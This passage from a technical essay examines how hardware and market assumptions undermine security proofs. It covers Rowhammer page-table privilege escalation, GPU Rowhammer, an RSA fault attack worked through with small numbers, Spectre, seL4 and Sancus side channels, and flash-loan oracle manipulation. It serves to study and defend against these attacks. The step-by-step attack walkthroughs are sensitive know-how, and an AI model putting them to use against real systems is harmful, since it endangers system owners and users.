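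The second attack was on the Linux kernel, by way of its page tables. Programs use virtual addresses, and the processor looks up the matching physical location in a page table. The kernel writes these tables and ordinary programs can't, which is how the kernel keeps programs apart. Each entry holds the number of a physical page, a block of 4 kilobytes. The attack works like this:

1. The program hammers its own memory until it finds a cell that flips. Flips tend to be repeatable, so it can use the same cell later. It discards cells in useless positions. In a page-table entry, for example, flipping bit 12 produces the number of another real page, while setting bit 51 produces a number too large for the machine.
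2. It hands the page containing the weak cell back to the kernel and maps the same file into its address space thousands of times. The kernel has to create page tables for all these mappings, and they soon fill most of the memory. One of them will probably occupy the page with the weak cell.
3. It hammers again. The flip makes one entry point to a different physical page. Because page tables now fill most of the memory, that page is probably one of the program's own page tables.
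4. It searches its mappings for one that no longer shows the file. Through that mapping it can edit its own page table, and so give itself access to any page in the machine.

Seaborn and Dullien then overwrote the start of a standard utility that runs with administrator rights, and ran it.

Linux isn't a verified kernel, so this was not an escape in the strict sense. But a verified kernel also keeps its page tables in DRAM, and a proof that programs can't edit them assumes that the tables change only when the kernel writes to them.

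### What the second step added

Seaborn and Dullien needed little new physics. Their simplest method chose addresses at random. On a machine with 16 banks, two random addresses have a 1 in 16 chance of sharing a bank, which is good enough for a program that can try many pairs. They also found that hammering the rows on both sides of a victim row flips many more bits. To do this, they had to know how far apart neighbouring rows are in the address space, which they worked out for one laptop by trying different distances and seeing which produced the most flips.

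They added mostly knowledge of software: the layout of a page-table entry, how Linux allocates memory, and how to make it create many page tables. They also needed to know which bits were worth flipping, because a flip in the right page-table entry gives an attacker access to the whole machine, unlike a random flip in a photograph, which is useless.

Knowing that a page table is valuable to an attacker is a limited kind of payoff knowledge that involves no prices. An analyst can even derive it from the security property. If the theorem is that one program can't read another's memory, the analyst can use the processor manual to find which stored bits enforce this, which are those in the page tables.

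In *Understanding Rowhammer Attacks through the Lens of a Unified Reference Framework*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) also treat the attacker's goal impersonally. They divide every practical Rowhammer attack into its origin, intended implication and methodology. The intended implication is a technical result, so it can be catalogued alongside the methods. They recombined elements of earlier attacks and arrived at a new one that accumulates many small changes to memory.

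The manufacturers apparently didn't see the danger, which is the best argument that physical knowledge wasn't enough. Seaborn and Dullien point out that a memory standard for mobile devices already included protections against the effect, yet they found no public discussion of its security implications apart from the paper by Kim and colleagues. They suggest that vendors may have considered it only a reliability problem. That is a guess, since a company that understood the danger might also have kept quiet. If they're right, the vendors knew the physical facts but weren't in the habit of asking what happens when somebody causes an error on purpose.

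That habit still only requires assuming a worst-case attacker, not insight into anyone's mind. An engineer estimating reliability would find that ordinary programs almost never open one row 139,000 times in 64 milliseconds. An engineer who assumes a worst-case attacker asks instead whether any program can, and five instructions and a jump are enough. The reliability researchers took this step themselves, in a few sentences of a paper on another subject.

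Physical knowledge might not be necessary for the discovery either. In principle, someone could run random patterns of memory accesses, check for changes, and find the flips without knowing what a capacitor is. They would have to be lucky, though, because the accesses would need to bypass the cache and keep alternating between two rows of one bank. Seaborn and Dullien could use random addresses because Kim and colleagues had already described these requirements.

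### Twelve years of repairs

The fastest repair was to refresh the memory more often. This slows the computer and uses more energy, but according to Mutlu it was the only practical option for machines already in use. It also didn't always work. On one laptop, Seaborn and Dullien could flip a bit in under five minutes. After a firmware update that they think increased the refresh rate, they could still flip one, but it took almost 40 minutes.

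Kim and colleagues had proposed something cheaper, called PARA. Whenever a row is activated, the hardware also refreshes its neighbours with a small probability. Suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000 for each neighbour. The probability that a neighbour gets no refresh during 139,000 activations is then

0.999^139,000 ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰.

The calculation holds for any program, whatever its pattern of accesses, so the designer doesn't have to imagine an attack.

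Memory manufacturers mostly relied on target row refresh (TRR), in which the chip tries to detect rows that a program is hammering and refreshes their neighbours. The manufacturers kept the details secret and advertised their DDR4 chips with TRR as free of Rowhammer. In 2020 the TRRespass attack disproved this by hammering many rows at once. Mutlu, who worked on TRRespass, says a later project almost completely reverse-engineered the protection in every chip it tested. That project used cells that leak quickly as detectors. If such a cell keeps its value when the researchers withhold the normal refreshes, the hidden protection must have refreshed it.

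Unlike PARA, TRR is thus built on an expectation of what hammering will look like. Attackers could experiment on a chip to find out which patterns it detected, then use different ones. Meanwhile, chips became easier to disturb. Mutlu reports that by 2023 about 10,000 activations were enough to disturb the most advanced ones.

DDR5, the next generation, resisted for longer. Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, reverse-engineered its protection and found far fewer blind spots, spread over many refresh intervals. An attack that exploits them has to stay synchronized with thousands of refresh operations, so theirs detects when it has missed one and corrects itself. It flipped bits on all 15 devices they tested and gained full control of an ordinary DDR5 machine in as little as 109 seconds. The 100% success rate needs some caution, because Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still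 vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* reports that all 15 devices came from one manufacturer, SK Hynix, and that the team used a single AMD platform. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, written by collaborators on the project, says that work on other hardware is continuing.

Researchers have since repeated the two steps of 2014 and 2015 on graphics processors (GPUs), again about nine months apart. In July 2025, University of Toronto researchers presented GPUHammer, which The Hacker News (2026) calls the first practical Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6 memory. It could badly reduce the accuracy of a machine-learning model, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise*, it did not achieve targeted control.

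In April 2026 three teams announced attacks that corrupt the GPU's own page tables. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, describes two of them, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which also take over the computer's main memory. Both work only if the owner has not turned on the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach.

The third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), succeeds with the IOMMU on. According to the researchers' summary, reprinted in Semiconductor Engineering's *GPU Rowhammer Attacks Beyond Data Corruption* (2026), an unprivileged program first gains control of the GPU's memory, then exploits newly discovered bugs in NVIDIA's driver to gain administrator access to the whole machine. The attack belongs to two classes, because the bit flips took physical knowledge, while the driver bugs were coding errors that someone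 could find by reading or testing the software.

*GPUThor* (2026) makes the hammering itself stronger. Attacks on these GPUs must also access decoy rows, which draw the TRR mechanism away from the rows doing the damage. Earlier attacks made about as many accesses to the decoys as to the real targets. *GPUThor* uses an uneven pattern that repeats every six refresh intervals and reserves the last interval for decoys. It achieves up to 110,000 useful activations per refresh window, 6.6 times as many as before.

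The extra flips also defeat error-correcting memory, which many people had regarded as the remaining defence. The usual scheme corrects one wrong bit in a word and detects two. CyberInsider (2026) reports that the researchers observed 387 double errors and two triple errors, and that the hardware changed the triple ones to other wrong values. They gained administrator rights with error correction switched on. NVIDIA says the same patterns caused no flips in the GDDR6X and HBM2e memory that the researchers tested.

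Error correction has been known to be vulnerable to Rowhammer since 2014, when Kim and colleagues counted 2,266 words with three or more weak cells in a single module and concluded that the scheme was not failsafe. Nobody exploited this on a GPU until twelve years later, which suggests that building an exploit can be much harder than discovering the weakness, even when the discovery is public.

Researchers carried out all the attacks described here as demonstrations. These attacks are poor evidence about prediction, because a researcher can benefit from publishing an attack even if a thief might never make money from it.

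### Putting the flips into the model

An engineer can add bit flips to the model and prove that they don't matter, instead of preventing them. Berger and Naseredini did this in 2026 with the proof assistant Lean.

In an ordinary model, writing to location x turns one memory into exactly one other memory. In theirs, each read or write of x produces a probability distribution over possible memories, because the access may also flip bits nearby. They call the distance over which an access can do damage the blast radius. Let V(x) be the set of locations within the blast radius of x, and let L be the set of locations the program needs. The proof has three main hypotheses:

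- An access to x can cause flips only inside V(x).
- If x is in L, then V(x) contains nothing from L.
- The program reads and writes only locations in L.

By the theorem, every outcome with nonzero probability after any number of steps matches the fault-free run in the contents of L, the point the program has reached, and the sequence of accesses it has made.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the faulty run and the ordinary run agree on L so far. The next access is to some x in L, by the third hypothesis, so both runs read or write the same value. Any flip occurs in V(x), by the first hypothesis, and V(x) is disjoint from L, by the second. The two runs therefore still agree on L, and their decisions at the next step will be the same.

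For example, suppose accessing a row can flip bits up to two rows away, and a program stores x in row 10 and y in row 20. It sets x to 1 and then keeps increasing y. The flips can reach only rows 18, 19, 21 and 22, so x stays 1. If y were in row 11 instead, x could change at any moment, although the program never writes to it again. Moving y back to row 20 would not protect x if the program also used some forgotten variable z in row 11. The third hypothesis rules out this case.

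The flip probabilities don't appear in the theorem, which holds even if every access corrupts everything in its blast radius. An attacker who could choose the flips would be selecting a distribution the theorem already covers, so Berger and Naseredini don't have to describe what an attacker knows or wants.

The theorem does not cover a hostile program running alongside the verified program, because faults in their model come only from the verified program's own accesses. The memory layout therefore has to keep every row the hostile program can reach at a safe distance too. Their model also leaves out how charge loss builds up over repeated activations, which is central to the physics of Rowhammer. They expect the proof to extend to this case, which seems plausible because the induction depends on where flips land, not on when or why they occur.

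Someone still has to supply physical knowledge, in the form of the blast radius and the map from addresses to rows. Manufacturers don't publish the map, and the radius must be measured separately for each device. A careless measurement could underestimate the radius. For example, an attack called Half-Double flips bits beyond the immediate neighbours by combining accesses to rows at different distances, so a tester who hammered single rows might miss those flips.

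Engineers had used separation long before anyone proved it sound. *CAn't Touch This* (2016) points out that data in separate regions of virtual memory can still be adjacent on the chip, and extends the separation to physical memory. The best-known version of this defense, CATT, puts unused rows between the kernel's memory and all other memory. *CATTmew* (2018) defeated it by hammering buffers that are inside the kernel's protected region but that ordinary programs can also access, such as video buffers. In the theorem's terms, the layout had failed to keep attackers away from L. Discovering this took knowledge of Linux and its drivers, but no new physics.

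### Using heat to break a virtual machine

Attackers exploited memory errors long before Rowhammer. In fault injection, someone deliberately makes hardware compute incorrectly, for instance by disturbing its voltage or heating it. This usually requires physical access to the device, but Rowhammer does not.

In 2003 Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel used memory errors to attack Java virtual machines, which run untrusted programs safely by enforcing types. A Java program can't treat a number as a memory address, or one type of object as another, so it can't access memory it doesn't own. Their program followed these rules and waited for a memory error to flip a bit.

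The program first fills memory with objects of one type, B, whose fields all point to a single object of another type, A. If a bit flips in one of these pointers, the pointer will probably lead into one of the many B objects, which the program then reads as if it were an A. Following a field from there gives the program two variables of different types that refer to the same object. One type has a number where the other has a pointer, so the program can write any number through the first variable and use it as an address through the second, which lets it read or change any memory the virtual machine can reach.

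The researchers caused memory errors by heating the chips with a lamp. They couldn't control which bit would flip, so they arranged the memory to make almost any flip useful. About 70% of single-bit errors in the program's data were enough for the attack to succeed. Seaborn and Dullien did much the same when they filled a machine's memory with page tables. They cite this work as evidence that security researchers already knew bit flips were exploitable.

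The attack also works against proof-carrying code, where each program comes with a proof of its safety that the computer checks before running it. The proof relies on an assumption about memory that the lamp makes false.

### A wrong signature that reveals the key

A single wrong answer can reveal a secret key, even if the attacker never touches the memory where the key is stored. In 1997, Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton published the classic example, which concerns RSA, a widely used method for signing messages. Arjen Lenstra found a simpler form of the attack.

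An RSA signer chooses two large prime numbers p and q, publishes their product N and a number e, and keeps the primes secret. Anyone can check a signature s on a message m by confirming that sᵉ leaves the remainder m when divided by N. Creating a signature requires a secret number that is easy to calculate from p and q, so anyone who can factor N can forge the signer's signatures.

In a small example of an RSA signature, the primes are p = 7 and q = 11, so N = 77, the public exponent is e = 7, and the message is m = 5. To save time, many signers calculate the signature separately for each prime and then combine the results. The correct signature leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7 and remainder 4 when divided by 11, so it is 26, the only number below 77 that meets both conditions.

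Now suppose a fault flips one bit in the second half, turning 4 (binary 100) into 6 (binary 110). The signer combines 5 and 6 and releases 61. The attacker checks this signature in the usual way:

61⁷ mod 77 = 19.

The result should have been 5. The attacker subtracts, 19 − 5 = 14, and calculates the greatest common divisor:

gcd(14, 77) = 7.

That is one of the secret primes, and 77 ÷ 7 = 11 is the other.

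The trick works because half of the calculation was right. The faulty signature is still correct with respect to 7 but not 11, so the difference of 14 is a multiple of 7 but not of 11. The same argument applies to primes hundreds of digits long, for which factoring N directly is infeasible but finding a greatest common divisor takes a fraction of a second.

The original version of the attack compares a correct signature with a faulty one on the same message. Here, gcd(61 − 26, 77) is also 7. Lenstra's version needs only the faulty signature and the message. The attacker must know exactly what number the signer signed, so random padding that the attacker can't see makes a scheme harder to attack this way.

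An attacker can discover the mathematical weakness without physical knowledge, by supposing that one half of the calculation is wrong and working out what follows. Causing the fault takes some physical knowledge, but the attacker does not need to be precise, because any error in one half will do as long as the other half stays correct. The attack requires no knowledge of incentives, since the signer's proof is itself supposed to guarantee that the key stays secret. The attacker may also no longer need access to the device. Mutlu's survey of later work includes *Jolt*, a 2023 paper on recovering the signing keys of encrypted web connections through Rowhammer faults.

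A signer can defend itself by checking each signature before releasing it. In the example, it would calculate 19 instead of 5 and discard the 61. The check takes little computation because e is usually small, and it works whatever caused the fault. To get past it, an attacker would have to cause a second fault during the check, which takes much more precise timing than the first.

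## Side channels that the hardware model left out

A side channel leaks a secret while the hardware still computes every answer correctly, unlike a fault, which makes it compute a wrong one. A proof that a program computes the right answers therefore doesn't protect against side channels. HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, explains that even a chip design without bugs can leak, because secret data can affect the timing of events inside the chip without changing any result the programmer sees.

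Whether a proof of confidentiality covers such a leak depends on what its model lets the attacker observe. The property that engineers usually prove is noninterference. Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, write it as

A[T(s₀)] ≡ₒ A[T(s₁)] for all secrets s₀ and s₁.

Here T is the trusted program, s is its secret, A is the attacker's code, and O is the set of things the attacker can observe. The statement holds if the two runs look the same to anyone who sees only O.

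In their simplest example, the program compares a secret bit with 0 and, only if the bit is 0, writes the number 42 to a private memory location. If O contains just the memory and registers that the attacker may read, the two possible runs look identical and the program is provably secure. Adding to O a timer that the attacker starts beforehand and reads afterwards makes the same program on the same chip insecure. The timer shows 12 cycles if the secret is 0 and 5 if it is 1, because the extra write and a jump take 7 cycles.

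### The covert channel in seL4

The seL4 team's 2012 information-flow proof deliberately left time out of O. It also accidentally left out a piece of storage, the processor state that Anna Lyons found within a month of the team's warning.

The ARM instruction LDREX reads a memory location and sets a marker inside the processor. STREX writes to a location only if the marker is still set, and returns whether the write succeeded. Suppose two programs that seL4 must isolate from each other take turns on the processor. To send a 1, the sender executes LDREX just before its turn ends, and to send a 0 it leaves the marker clear. The kernel didn't change the marker when it switched programs, so the receiver could try STREX on a location of its own and read the bit from whether the write succeeded, at least on a chip that doesn't also compare the two addresses. This is a covert channel, a side channel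 with a willing sender.

The proof missed this because two runs of a model can't differ in something the model doesn't contain. According to Murray and van Oorschot, within months the team began a proof over a much fuller model of the ARM instruction set, to see whether the kernel needed to clear any other state.

According to ARM's manual, some instructions return an "UNKNOWN" value, which may vary from one moment to the next. The fuller model also has a gap here, because it represents every such value by a single constant. One could therefore prove that an instruction always returns the same unknown result, though real chips don't guarantee this. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that this harms the isolation proofs, because the manual also prohibits unknown values from revealing anything a program couldn't otherwise learn.

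A more worrying example is the new scheduler that the seL4 team introduced to make its proof about storage channels work. The team noted that this scheduler might create timing channels, which the proof would not reveal because it does not model time.

### Spectre and the bounds check

Murray and van Oorschot don't spell out the proof for their bounds-check example, but it would be short. The code reads a[i] into r only if i is a valid index into the list a. The data cache is divided into sets, and data at a given memory address can be cached in only one of them. The claim to be proved is that the code changes only the sets that could hold i, r or the list.

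The proof would have two cases. If i is within the list, the code touches i, a[i] and r. If it isn't, the code skips the read and touches only i. The code touches no other memory in either case, so no other set changes. The proof is complete in a model where the processor finishes the comparison before it starts the read.

Real processors often use speculative execution, predicting the result of the comparison and starting the read before the comparison finishes. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the value it read, but a copy stays in the cache, so the claim is false.

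To exploit this, an attacker needs code that uses r in another read. Suppose the list has 16 items and the attacker can choose i.

1. The attacker runs the code many times with valid values of i, so that the processor comes to predict that the check will pass.
2. The attacker pushes the list's length out of the cache, which makes the comparison slow.
3. The attacker supplies i = 5,000, which happens to be the position of a secret byte with the value 83. The processor reads the byte and, still without the result of the comparison, reads entry 83 of a second table.
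4. The comparison finishes, and the processor discards both values.
5. The attacker times a read of each of the table's 256 entries. Entry 83 comes back much faster than the others, because it is already in the cache.

Constructing this attack took physical knowledge, specifically of undocumented timing behaviour. Whether discovering it took the same knowledge is harder to judge, because researchers had identified the general problem long before. In about 2005, David Molnar and colleagues proposed a way to prove that programs resist timing attacks. In their model, the attacker sees which instruction the program is executing at every step, and the proof assumes that each instruction takes a fixed time. They warned that this assumption fails on some processors because of caches, instructions whose timing depends on their data, and speculative execution.

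The fact that speculation affects timing was in print some thirteen years before Spectre, but it is too vague to help an analyst much, as is "the hardware works correctly". Spectre broke the assumption that a read after a failed bounds check leaves no trace in the cache. Stating that assumption required knowing what a processor does and doesn't undo after a wrong prediction, but not who wanted the secret or why.

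### A small chip and a theorem about interrupts

A processor can be hard to model completely even if it doesn't speculate. *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) points out that microcontrollers, the small processors in appliances and sensors, usually have simple cores and don't let an attacker run code at the same time as the victim. It suggests that this may be why research on timing channels neglected microcontrollers.

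Sancus is an open-source security extension for the 16-bit MSP430 chip. It lets a program run in an enclave, a region of memory that the rest of the system can't read or change even if an attacker controls all the other software. In 2018 researchers found that interrupts could leak what happens inside. An interrupt makes the processor stop its current program and run a piece of code called a handler, but only after it finishes the current instruction. An attacker who sets a timer to interrupt the enclave can measure this delay, which is longer for a 6-cycle instruction than for a 1-cycle one. In the 2024 talk *Beyond the Surface*, Jo Van Bulck gave the example of recovering keystrokes this way.

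Two years later Busi, Noorman and colleagues, in *Provably Secure Isolation for Interruptible Enclaved Execution on Small Microprocessors*, proposed a repair with a proof. The processor adds idle cycles so that the delay before the handler starts is always the same, and adds more when it returns to the enclave. The theorem compares two attackers, H without interrupts and L with them. For any two enclaves M and M′,

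M ≃ₕ M′ if and only if M ≃ₗ M′,

where ≃ means that the attacker can't tell the enclaves apart. The useful direction is from left to right. A programmer who has made an enclave safe against an attacker without interrupts doesn't have to think about interrupts at all. Researchers call this version of the design Sancus_V.

### What "Mind the Gap" found

In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) attacked Sancus_V and VRASED, a design that lets a remote party verify what software a device contains. Böhme's list of nine exploitable assumptions covers these two embedded designs. The attacks exploited flaws ranging from simple programming errors to a new kind of side channel, and each violated a property that the designers had proved.

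Bognar and colleagues trace the attacks to three causes:

- In an implementation-model mismatch, the circuit doesn't do what the model describes.
- A missing attacker capability is something a real attacker can do but the modelled one can't.
- A deductive error is a mistake in the reasoning itself.

*Bridging the Gap* lists seven mismatches in Sancus_V, two of which concern timing. In the model, no instruction takes more than 6 cycles, but one actually takes 7, so the padding is too short. The first instruction after a return from an interrupt takes one cycle longer than it should, so two branches that a programmer has balanced no longer match in timing.

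The other five are errors of logic. For instance, in the model an enclave cannot write to unprotected memory, but the circuit allowed it. Suppose an enclave branches on a secret. One branch writes 42 to unprotected memory and then idles for a cycle, while the other idles first and then writes. Both take equally long and leave 42 in memory. But an attacker who interrupts during the first cycle can tell which branch is running by checking whether the 42 is there yet, because the padding hides only how long the current instruction took.

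The new side channel uses direct memory access. A device with this access shares the memory bus with the processor, and when both need it in the same cycle, one has to wait. An attacker can learn when the enclave uses memory by watching for these delays.

Bognar and colleagues ran all their attack experiments in a simulator that reproduces the design cycle by cycle, so they didn't need laboratory equipment like the heat chamber that led to Rowhammer.

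### Automating the search

Bognar and colleagues did their analysis by hand. ALVIE, the tool that *Bridging the Gap* introduces, automates much of it.

The user first lists the instructions an enclave may use, the observations that matter, and the attacker's possible actions, such as starting an enclave or setting a timer for k cycles. ALVIE then assembles programs from these lists, runs them on a simulator generated from Sancus's design files, and learns a state machine that predicts what the attacker would observe after any sequence of actions. It learns four such machines, one for each combination of attacker (with or without interrupts) and secret (0 or 1). If the attacker can tell the secrets apart only with interrupts, the theorem is false for the real design, and ALVIE can then write out the attack in Sancus's assembly language.

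ALVIE can't try every sequence, so it samples. When it checks a candidate machine for the r-th time, it runs

(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + r ln 2)

random sequences, rounded up. Busi, Focardi and Luccio chose ε = δ = 0.01, which gives 530 sequences for the first check and about 69 more for each later one. If the machine predicts them all correctly, then with probability at least 99% it is wrong on at most 1% of sequences. The comparison uses four machines, and 0.99⁴ is about 0.96, so both figures fall to roughly 96% for the whole analysis.

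This is good evidence about typical behaviour but weaker evidence about attackers, because the percentages refer to randomly drawn sequences and an attacker who understands the chip can deliberately choose a rare one.

The search took between an hour and a couple of days on a large server. ALVIE found six of the seven known mismatches in the original design, and missed the seventh only because it could not yet create several enclaves. It also confirmed that Bognar and colleagues' repairs for those six worked. It then found two undocumented mismatches in the latest version of Sancus, which had all the repairs in place.

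A forbidden read or write resets the chip, and an enclave can also reset it explicitly. In the model, both instead raise an exception, which runs a handler that the attacker can write. Suppose one branch makes a forbidden read and then idles for a cycle, while the other idles first and then makes the read. Without interrupts, the chip resets either way. If the attacker sets an interrupt for the first cycle, the interrupt handler runs only in the branch that idles first, because the other branch resets the chip before the handler can run.

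ALVIE also found a bug that leaks nothing. An enclave that jumps into its own data sends the chip into an endless loop, but the loop still responds to interrupts, so the attacker sees the same thing in both branches.

ALVIE automatically discovered undocumented hardware behaviour when it measured an extra cycle that an instruction could take after an interrupt. It needed no prior description of the behaviour or explanation of its cause. But people had decided to count cycles and had written the enclave templates in which the extra one mattered. They had also fixed what the attacker could do, so ALVIE could not have found the side channel through the memory bus. All attacks that depend on a missing attacker capability are outside its stated scope. ALVIE checks whether the circuit matches the theorem for a given attacker, and the model of that attacker can be as incomplete as the one in the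 proof.

### Six cycles either way

The obvious way to fix the two new mismatches was to make the chip raise an exception, as the model does. *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, by Busi, Degano and colleagues, then showed that the theorem was false in the model as well.

Their counterexample is an enclave that branches on a secret number:

- If the secret isn't zero, the enclave idles for two instructions of 1 cycle each and then attempts a forbidden write that takes 4 cycles.
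- If the secret is zero, it goes straight to a forbidden write that takes 6 cycles.

The processor raises the exception only when the offending instruction has finished. That happens after 6 cycles in both branches (1 + 1 + 4 in one of them), so an attacker without interrupts sees the same exception at the same time whichever branch runs.

An attacker who can use interrupts sets the timer to go off in the first of these cycles. If the secret isn't zero, the interrupt arrives during a 1-cycle instruction, which finishes normally, and the interrupt handler runs. If the secret is zero, the interrupt arrives during the 6-cycle write and has to wait until it finishes. The violation then takes priority over the interrupt, and the exception handler runs instead. The attacker wrote both handlers, so they can tell from which one runs whether the secret is zero. The padding doesn't prevent this, because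 it only equalises the timing.

An attacker can therefore tell the two enclaves apart only by using interrupts, which the theorem says is impossible. The theorem was proved by hand from about 35 pages of definitions, and until then nobody had reported a mistake in its logic. Busi and colleagues see this as a reason to have a machine check such proofs.

In their corrected model, the exception handler starts when the offending instruction begins. The real chip can't detect a violation that early, so they suggest waiting exactly 6 cycles from the start of the instruction. The handler then runs after 2 + 6 = 8 cycles if the secret isn't zero and after 6 if it is. Somewhat surprisingly, this repair makes the secret visible even to an attacker without interrupts. The theorem still holds for this enclave, because it guarantees only that interrupts reveal nothing more to an attacker. Programmers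 are now responsible for avoiding code whose timing depends on a secret.

### How much physics the flaws required

Counting the flaws in these two designs roughly tests the division between kinds of knowledge. The table covers the seven mismatches, the memory-bus side channel, ALVIE's two discoveries and the counterexample to the theorem.

| Flaw | Knowledge needed to find it |
|---|---|
| One instruction takes 7 cycles, and the model allows 6 | Physical (timing) |
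| The first instruction after an interrupt takes an extra cycle | Physical (timing) |
| Delays on the memory bus reveal memory accesses | Physical (timing) |
| An attacker can resume an enclave more than once | Neither |
| An interrupt handler can restart an interrupted enclave | Neither |
| Several enclaves can exist at once | Neither |
| Enclaves can access unprotected memory | Neither |
| Enclaves can change how interrupts behave | Neither |
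| A forbidden read or write resets the chip | Neither |
| An enclave can reset the chip itself | Neither |
| In the model, an exception displaces a waiting interrupt | Neither |

Three of the eleven cases needed physical knowledge, none needed knowledge of incentives, and eight needed neither. The last row is a deductive error, so it isn't an escape by the definition used here. Excluding it leaves three cases that needed physical knowledge and seven that needed neither kind.

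Even the three physical cases are borderline. They count as physical because they concern timing that neither the hardware model nor the manual guarantees, but the design files are public, so anyone can run them in a simulator. On a closed commercial chip, finding the same facts would have taken careful measurement.

The sample is also small and far from random. It comes from research prototypes with no caches or speculation, and Van Bulck reports a total of more than 16 mismatches and omissions in the two designs. Still, it shows that a hardware flaw needn't involve much physics, since most of these were ordinary programming mistakes in a hardware description language.

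### Fuzzing commercial processors

Intel and AMD don't publish their designs, so a tool that looks for leaks in their processors has to test how the chips behave. Revizor does this by generating short random programs and running each with many different inputs. It compares the results with a simple model of what a program may reveal, such as the addresses it reads when there is no speculation. If two inputs should look the same under the model but leave different traces in the chip's cache, the chip leaks more than the model allows. Revizor found Spectre without being programmed to look for it, along with several other known leaks and some new variants.

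A later version of the tool tests for leaks across the boundaries between programs, the kernel and virtual machines. Its developers, at Microsoft and ETH Zurich, ran it on six processors and found four new leaks. In July 2025 AMD published fixes for some of them, which it called transient scheduler attacks. Automated testing had therefore discovered flaws in products that people were using, without any information about what an attacker might steal.

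Revizor's developers built it to measure the cache after Spectre had shown that speculation leaves traces there. It would miss a leak that affects only power consumption or some structure it doesn't measure. People also have to write the model of permitted leaks. If the model permits too much, Revizor doesn't report real leaks, and if it permits too little, Revizor keeps reporting known ones.

Engineers with access to a design can attempt a proof instead of sampling. One group tried to prove that the running time of certain instructions doesn't depend on their data, and found a violation in Ibex, an open processor core that other engineers had already verified extensively.

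### Proving something about time

The researchers behind seL4 have been working on its timing channels under the name time protection, and Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom, Tom Chothia and Gernot Heiser described a prototype in 2019. The kernel divides large shared caches by giving each program physical memory that maps to its own part of the cache. It can't divide smaller structures, such as the branch predictor, so it resets them whenever it switches programs. The reset takes longer if the last program left a lot of modified data behind, and that delay would leak information about the program. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next program.

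Manufacturers don't publish the exact timing of every instruction, but Gernot Heiser, Gerwin Klein and Toby Murray argued that you can prove one program doesn't influence another's timing without it. The proof can treat running time as an unknown function of the hardware's state. If one program can't influence any of the state on which another's timing depends, it can't influence that timing, whatever the function is.

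This removes most of the physics from the proof, but someone still has to list all the state that affects timing. The marker that Lyons found shows how easily such a list can miss an entry. The hardware must also be able to reset any listed state that the kernel can't divide. Researchers have added an instruction for this to an open RISC-V processor and proved a form of time protection for an abstract operating system. The proofs of seL4 itself still leave timing out, as its developers acknowledge in their list of assumptions.

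Commercial processors may not reset as thoroughly as their manuals suggest. In May 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Branch Privilege Injection, an attack on Intel processors. These chips label each branch prediction with the privilege level of the code it came from, to stop ordinary programs from influencing predictions inside the kernel. However, the predictor records updates after a short delay. If the processor switches to the kernel during that delay, an ordinary program's update can get the kernel's label. Pending updates could also survive the instruction that is supposed to flush the predictor.

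In January 2026 researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, disclosed StackWarp, an attack on AMD's protected virtual machines. AMD designed these machines so that even the host computer's owner can't interfere with them. But by switching an undocumented control bit at the right moment, the host can shift a protected machine's stack pointer, which tells a program where its temporary data is. StackWarp corrupts a calculation instead of timing it, and the researchers used it to recover an RSA key from a single faulty signature.

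## Oracle manipulation and other economic exploits

A smart contract can meet its specification, run on hardware that computes every step correctly, and still lose its money to an attacker. This can happen when the proof relies on an assumption about a market, such as the price of a token or the presence of rival bidders, that turns out to be false.

### A loan that is correct at any price

Consider again a contract that lends up to 75% of the value of a customer's collateral. If the customer deposits q tokens and the price oracle reports a price p, the theorem is

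loan ≤ 0.75 × q × p.

This holds for every value of p, but the lender is safe only if 0.75 × q × p is no more than q × m, where m is the price at which it could sell the tokens. The lender therefore relies on the domain hypothesis that the oracle's price is never more than a third above the selling price.

Many oracles take their price from an automated market maker, a contract that holds a pool of two assets and lets anyone swap one for the other. In the simplest design, every trade must leave the product of the two holdings unchanged, and the ratio of the holdings is the price. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and 100,000 dollars, so that a token costs 100 dollars and the product is 100 million. Ignoring fees, the attack goes like this:

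1. The attacker takes out a flash loan of 100,000 dollars.
2. The attacker buys 500 tokens from the pool with it. The pool now has 500 tokens and 200,000 dollars, which keeps the product at 100 million, and the price is 200,000 ÷ 500 = 400 dollars.
3. The attacker deposits the 500 tokens with the lender. At the oracle's price they are worth 200,000 dollars, so the contract lends 150,000.
4. The attacker repays the flash loan and keeps 50,000 dollars.

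The lender is left with tokens worth 50,000 dollars at the usual price and a debt of 150,000 that nobody will repay, so it has lost 100,000, twice what the attacker gained. The other 50,000 is in the pool, which now pays far too much for tokens. Anyone who can buy 500 tokens elsewhere for 50,000 dollars can sell them to the pool for 100,000, and the attacker may well be the first to do so. The sale also brings the pool's price back to 100.

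Buying a fraction f of the pool's tokens costs 100,000 × f/(1 − f) dollars, and the tokens then secure a loan of 75,000 × f/(1 − f)² dollars. The attack is profitable only if the loan exceeds the cost, which requires f to be more than 25%. But the oracle's price is already a third too high once someone has bought about 134 tokens, or 13.4%. Someone who bought 200 would spend 25,000 dollars and borrow about 23,400, losing about 1,600 dollars, while the lender would lose about 3,400. The domain hypothesis can therefore fail even when no one can profit, and an analyst who looked only for profitable attacks would miss that.

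An attacker can also profit by pushing a price down. *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, gives a simplified version of an attack that cost the lender Deus Finance $3.1 million. A customer has deposited 100 ether, worth 4,000 dollars each, and owes 100,000 dollars. The pool holds 100 ether and 400,000 dollars. The attacker sells 100 ether to the pool for 200,000 dollars, which lowers the price to 1,000 dollars. The customer's debt now appears to exceed 80% of the collateral's value, and the contract lets anyone pay off such a debt and take the collateral. The attacker pays 100,000 dollars, receives ether worth 400,000 dollars, and reverses the first trade. This time the loss falls on another customer, and the lender is repaid in full.

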